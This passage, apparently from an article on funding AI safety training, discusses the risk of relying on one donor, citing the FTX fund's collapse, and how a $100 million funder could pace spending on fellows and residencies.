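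The risk is that the other donors never arrive, or leave again. This happened to AI safety in 2022, when the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX made far more money available and then collapsed with the exchange within a year. Some people had left jobs to start new projects and then had to compete for the remaining funding. The head of an animal charity told KSL that effective altruists, many of whom fund AI safety, have since learned not to rely too much on any one donor.

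A funder can limit the damage by promising less growth and more time. With $100 million, it might spend $8 million a year on 100 extra fellows and set aside another $8 million at the start so that the last group could finish if no other donor appeared. It could also pay for residencies only where the employer agrees to consider keeping the person afterwards. The new mentors would then be ready to use a surge if one came. Otherwise, the funder would have paid for several years of ordinary research and training, and given up other uses of the money.
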